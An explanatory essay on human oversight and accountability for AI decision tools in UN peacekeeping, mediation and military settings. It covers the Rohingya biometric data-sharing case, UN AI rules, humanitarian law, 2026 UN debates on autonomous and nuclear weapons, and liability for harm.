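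Organisations can unintentionally make it harder to reject a name than to approve it. If officers must justify every name they strike out but not the names they leave in, tired officers will leave names in. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either decision removes this imbalance. The record also helps a supervisor see whether officers are checking the names. If one mark in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 marks on a list are right is about 0.2 percent. An officer who approved all 60 probably did not check them or had no way to find the mistakes.

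The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned an earlier Security Council debate that fast tools for targeting or detention could lead to "simple rubber-stamping", in a statement titled *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*. In June 2026, the ICRC added in *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* that such tools sometimes leave less time to verify a target, and that they distance operators from the effects of their decisions.

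Naming a decision-maker without meeting the other conditions can be worse than naming nobody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The officer with one hour for 60 names is in that position, while the commander who set the deadline is overlooked.

Some actions can't wait for this much deliberation. If a sensor detects incoming shells, a siren should sound at once, since a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. A commander still has authority over the siren if they chose the rule that triggers it, know how often the rule is wrong and can change it. The same arrangement would be unacceptable for the list of former fighters, because a man left off it may lose his income and go back to the armed group.

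### Decisions that critics would never delegate

Most critics put killing first among the decisions that machines should not make. Some of their objections are about reliability, such as the risk that a machine will fail to recognise a soldier who is surrendering, and better technology could weaken these. Other objections would apply even to a machine that made no legal errors. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative argued in 2023 that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical.

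The difference between what is legal and what is ethical matters in practice. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and chose not to fire because the man was bathing or holding up his trousers. The law allowed them to shoot, and a machine built to apply the law correctly would have fired.

The strongest reply is that people also kill by mistake, out of fear or for revenge. If a machine killed fewer civilians, insisting on human decisions would lead to more deaths. The ICRC answers that promoters of new weapons have made such claims before, advertising chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. That history is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't settle what to do if the evidence is found. The disagreement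 would then be about whether someone must be answerable for each death, even if more people die as a result.

Critics would also keep decisions about detention and nuclear weapons with people. In mediation, too, no program can consent for the parties, and a leader who signs because a score looked good will struggle to defend the agreement to his followers. In a 2026 account of a panel on data for peace, the UN System Staff College (UNSSC) writes that decisions on peace and security must stay explainable and politically grounded.

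### What the parties should know about a mediator's tool

A party that accepts a mediator has not agreed to every software tool the mediator uses. How much the mediator should disclose depends on what the tool does. A general notice at the start of the talks is enough for software that translates public documents. The mediator should get a party's permission before entering its confidential statements into a tool. If a tool's output will influence what the mediator proposes, both sides need to know the tool's main assumptions.

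For any tool of the last two kinds, the parties should learn its name and version, who owns it and pays for it, what it stores and for how long, and who can open the records. Ownership can matter a great deal. Martínez and Volpi Hiebert (2025), in *Techno Solutionism and the Business of Conflict in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations*, write that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions over the court's investigation in Gaza. Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court. Whichever account is right, a party in dispute with the United States would want to know before the talks whether the mediator's archive is on an American company's servers.

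Mediators have serious reasons to keep their analysis private, but these don't justify hiding from a party that a tool is processing its statements. Hiding this could lose the mediator that party's trust. Mediators have always kept private notes on what each side might accept, and nobody expects to read them. With full disclosure, a party that wants to delay could also object to every tool in turn, or learn how a tool works and feed it misleading statements.

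Consent also means that a party can refuse, so the mediator needs a way to continue without the tool. Host governments can refuse tools in peacekeeping too, where a mission normally depends on their consent. Martínez and Volpi Hiebert report that the government of the Central African Republic forbids UN drones in some airspace, and that the mission there has spent less on drones than it had budgeted. A government whose own soldiers attack civilians has an obvious motive to keep cameras away, and the villagers who would benefit from the drones have no say in the decision.

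### Sharing the tool with both sides

If both delegations can use the same tool, as at the law of the sea conference, each can check the inputs for errors and doesn't have to trust the mediator's account of a result. Shared access also reduces the advantage of a rich government that could buy its own analysis.

Sharing a tool is riskier when it contains secrets. Suppose a mediator enters both sides' confidential minimums in the oilfield dispute, and the tool shows each delegation only whether the other would accept a given split. The government asks whether the armed group would accept 50 percent and gets a yes, then asks about 25 percent and gets a no, so the group's minimum lies between the two. Each further question roughly halves that range. After asking about 37.5, 31.25, 28.1, 29.7 and 30.5 percent, the government knows that the minimum is between 29.7 and 30.5 percent, even though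 each of its seven questions looked harmless.

The mediator can prevent this by accepting only proposals that both sides submit together, or by limiting each side to one question. A simpler solution is to share the formula and the public data, such as oil prices, and let each side enter its own values on its own computer. Equal access may still favour the delegation with more analysts, so the mediator can offer the weaker side an independent expert, who should not report to the mediator.

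Each side also needs a way to contest a result. It should be able to see the inputs that concern it, submit evidence against them and get a written answer from someone who did not build the tool. The mediator should not use the disputed result until that answer arrives. A deadline for objections keeps either side from using the procedure to stall. If the sides still disagree, the mediator can record both versions or set the result aside, which does little harm because the talks never legally depended on it.

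People outside the room also need this right, and they are less likely to have it. A former fighter may never learn that software has marked him as dangerous. The mission may have to protect whoever informed on him, but it can still describe its concern to him in general terms and let him answer it.

### The Rohingya refugees' data

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar, where the state denies most of them citizenship. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked their villages in August 2017. From 2018, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, recording their fingerprints and other personal details and issuing a "smart card" that they used to get aid.

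In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Almost all of the 24 refugees it interviewed said that staff had described registration as a condition for aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. One man who could read English noticed that his receipt, printed only in English, recorded his consent to the sharing, although he said nobody had asked him. Refugees who learned that Myanmar had cleared them to return hid in other camps because they were afraid that Bangladesh would send them back.

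UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said staff had asked refugees separately whether they agreed to let Bangladesh share their data with Myanmar, and had explained that they would get the same aid if they refused.

The two accounts conflict, and 24 interviews can't establish what staff told everyone else. Even if staff asked for consent, a mother who needs a card to feed her children may not believe an official who assures her that she can safely refuse. Many refugees had also made their fears known by going on strike over the registration in November 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR had made several risk assessments but had not fully assessed the impact of sharing the data.

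Myanmar had by then agreed to let about 42,000 people return, or 5 percent of the names it received, so the exchange had not yet helped the rest. In February 2021 the army that had driven the refugees out took full control of Myanmar's government, and with it the refugees' data. Human Rights Watch did not show that anyone had used the data to harm a refugee, and Bangladesh had not forced those cleared to return to go back. But nobody can recall the copies, which include fingerprints that refugees can't change.

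UNHCR was in a difficult position because Bangladesh was sheltering the refugees and wanted them to go home. If UNHCR had refused to take part in the registration, it might have lost its influence over how Bangladesh treated them. But the agencies could have used a better design and sent Myanmar only the records of people who asked to return, when they asked.

The case involved a registration database and no forecasting, but its lessons apply to any tool that stores people's identities:

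- **Collecting:** Record only what the task requires. A food programme has to stop people claiming twice, which doesn't require a file that a foreign ministry can read.
- **Asking:** Request permission to share data on a different day from aid registration, in a language people understand, and explain it aloud to those who cannot read.
- **Sharing:** Before each transfer, consider what the recipient could do with the data at its worst, including after a coup. Send the fewest records that will serve the purpose.
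- **Keeping:** Set a date for deletion, and tell people what the organisation has shared, with whom, and how to correct it.

Martínez and Volpi Hiebert wrote in October 2025 that the UN still had no standard mechanism for monitoring the risks of sharing data with companies and outside security forces. A mission's internal precautions against identifying informants do little to protect them if the mission then gives the whole file to someone else.

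### The United Nations' own rules

The heads of UN organisations endorsed ten *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* in 2022. They include a defined purpose, protection of privacy, transparency and human oversight. As a rule, UN organisations must not leave life-and-death decisions, or others that affect fundamental rights, to AI systems. The principles would cover the list of former fighters, but they don't specify how many minutes an officer should spend on each name. Each organisation has to turn them into working rules.

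The Secretary-General's 2024 guidance on human rights due diligence covers digital technology in general. Under it, a UN body should work out whose rights a system might harm before buying or using it, reduce the danger, watch for harm during use and report what it finds. A 2024 Secretary-General's bulletin on data protection governs personal data in the UN Secretariat, including peacekeeping missions. UNHCR has its own data policy.

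In May 2025, Tuvdendarjaa reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations* that the UN had not adopted a unified, binding policy on AI in peacekeeping. He attributed this to disagreement between states over surveillance and military AI, and to uncertainty about who would be accountable for a harmful decision.

The UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) took effect on 1 June 2026 and is mandatory for all peacekeeping personnel, though it covers only this one use of AI. Personnel may not make or repost AI-generated images, video or audio that people could mistake for real recordings, except in internal training materials. Even a stylised AI illustration of displaced people needs approval from the head of mission. Staff seeking approval must explain the risks, why the synthetic image is necessary, how they will limit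 harm, and who is responsible for remedying it.

The same procedure expressly excludes AI used for analysis or data processing, and most text drafting. A head of mission must therefore approve a drawing of a refugee camp, but the procedure does not cover software that ranks camps by their need for a patrol. Its list of related policies includes none on analytical tools. Tuvdendarjaa's finding still appears to hold for forecasts and recommendations.

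| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2022 | UN organisations, as a shared commitment | Each organisation |
| Human rights due diligence guidance, 2024 | UN bodies, as guidance | Their own managers |
| Data protection bulletin, 2024 | UN Secretariat and its missions | The Secretariat |
| Procedure on audiovisual content, 2026 | Peacekeeping personnel and their suppliers | Heads of mission, through correction or training |
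| Humanitarian law | Parties to armed conflict, and peacekeepers when they fight | National and military courts; sometimes the International Criminal Court |

### What humanitarian law covers

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies whatever technology an army uses. The ICRC repeats this in *Protection of health care in armed conflict* and adds that AI tools must support informed human judgement where lives are at stake. Even when acting on a recommendation from software, commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

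A 1999 Secretary-General's bulletin applies the main rules of international humanitarian law to UN forces when they take part in fighting. The countries that supply the soldiers are responsible for prosecuting any who break these rules.

The law is much less helpful with honest mistakes. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who reasonably believed a false identification may have committed no crime. The law also hardly applies to a biased summary of peace talks or a patrol that never arrived. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about how far this requirement covers software that only gives advice.

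National law fills some of the gaps. A private mediation group based in the European Union must follow EU data-protection law, so participants in its consultations can in principle complain to a regulator. The UN is immune from such proceedings. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many government tools.

### The Security Council debate of November 2026

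On 24 November 2026, Latvia's president chaired a Security Council open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. The speakers included representatives of 85 states and a vice-president of Microsoft, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said AI could help plan peace operations, provide evidence to mediators and consult thousands of people. He also warned that fabricated voices or videos can derail a peace process. When civilians die, he said, "The answer must never be 'the algorithm did it'." He wanted companies as well as governments to answer for harm, and proposed direct lines between states to prevent miscalculation.

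Vietnam's representative said that technology cannot replace political dialogue (VNA, *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use*, 2026). Russia's ambassador similarly said that it cannot replace building trust with the parties (TASS, *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). India warned that incomplete or manipulated data can undermine decisions (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026).

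The agreement is less impressive compared with votes on binding rules. Three days earlier, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had ended without a commitment to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called this "pushing the can down the road for two more years", while the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement.

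ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the Security Council that every attack requires human judgement, even if a system can apply humanitarian law accurately. Sada El-Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر* (2026) reports that she was not asking for a halt to all military AI. Speeches in an open debate create no obligations. A modest practical step came on 18 November, when an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security first met, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports.

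### General Assembly votes and the REAIM summits

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are generally not legally binding, though they can shape later treaties. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks on AI in the military domain. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States. A year earlier, only North Korea and Russia had voted against a related draft in committee. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

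Support has also shrunk at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present supported the declaration, and the United States and China did not. All three texts are voluntary, so states that endorse them face no penalty for ignoring them.

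These processes deal with armies. The mandate of the UN's new scientific panel on AI covers only non-military matters, and a Russian-sponsored resolution that a General Assembly committee passed by 79 votes to 57 in November 2026 also excludes military use, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Software for peacekeepers and mediators doesn't fit fully into either category, so diplomats in each forum may leave it to the other.

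### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024.

A year later the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* called the nuclear-armed states' votes in committee a sign of grave danger.

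The vote does not mean that those states want machines to launch missiles, because the resolution covers whole systems, from warning sensors to communications, while the earlier promises cover the decision to use a weapon. A government could keep its promise and still refuse outside demands about its radar software. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. In early December 2026, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for full human control, ETV Bharat's Telugu service reports. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

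Under the narrower promise, a president who has a few minutes, sees only a machine's assessment and expects to lose the country by waiting is still formally in control, but lacks the time and independent information that real authority requires. A stronger commitment would require a warning to come from at least two separate kinds of sensor and keep AI from choosing which options the president sees. Other states could not easily verify this commitment, because governments won't open their nuclear command systems to inspectors.

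### Who answers when people are harmed

Suppose a tool ranks a village as safe, the mission moves its patrol elsewhere, and raiders kill 30 people. Tuvdendarjaa lists the software developer, the UN mission, the host state and the contributing countries as parties that might be responsible. Each can blame another, because the developer supplied only a ranking, the mission followed an approved procedure, and the soldiers obeyed orders.

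Families would find it very hard to sue the UN because a 1946 convention gives it immunity from national courts, though the convention requires it to offer another way to settle private claims. A 1998 General Assembly resolution caps compensation for a death or injury in peacekeeping at 50,000 dollars, excludes damage that results from operational necessity, and normally gives people six months to claim. A family that knows about the raid at once may not learn about the ranking until years later, if ever.

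The clearest warning comes from Haiti, where UN peacekeepers introduced cholera in 2010 and about 10,000 people died. The UN rejected the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, apologised in 2016 and announced a fund, but states contributed only a small part of the $400 million he sought.

Contributing countries have less protection in their own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. It set the liability at 10 percent, its estimate of the men's chance of survival had they been allowed to stay. The same method could suit cases about decision tools, where nobody can prove that a patrol would have saved a particular person. If patrols would have prevented half of the raids like the one in question,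 a court could award half the damages. But the court would need the tool's ranking, its known error rate and the officer's reasons, and the claim could fail if the mission kept no record of them.

A mission can provide some remedy without waiting for a court. It can preserve the records as soon as harm occurs, tell the families that a tool contributed to the decision, and let someone outside the chain of command investigate. Its contract with the supplier can require the supplier to cooperate. For people who are still alive, such as a former fighter who wants his name taken off a list, correction matters as much as money. Payments may help survivors, but officials should not treat a compensation fund as permission to keep using a faulty tool.

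### How strict the rules should be

Guterres compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because somebody held the manufacturers to account. The US government rejects UN control of AI. AP (2026) reports that a US official told the General Assembly in February 2026 that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", and warned that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies. China has called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accuses unnamed powers of protecting a monopoly. Poorer states fear that strict rules written by others will keep them from getting the technology.

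States that want a treaty could negotiate one without the objectors, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. That ban changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European members have left since 2025 because they fear Russia. A treaty on military AI without the leading AI powers would have the same weakness.

The UN does not need a treaty to regulate its own missions. Jean-Pierre Lacroix approved the procedure on AI images with a signature, and he could extend its four questions about risk, necessity, precautions and responsibility to forecasts and patrol rankings. States would still have influence through budgets and mandates. If a demanding procedure delays approval by four months, staff may paste confidential reports into a chatbot on their own phones. Quick approval for low-risk tools would make this less likely.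 For other tools, peacekeepers could use the form they already use for AI images to explain, for example, why software should decide which camp looks safe.
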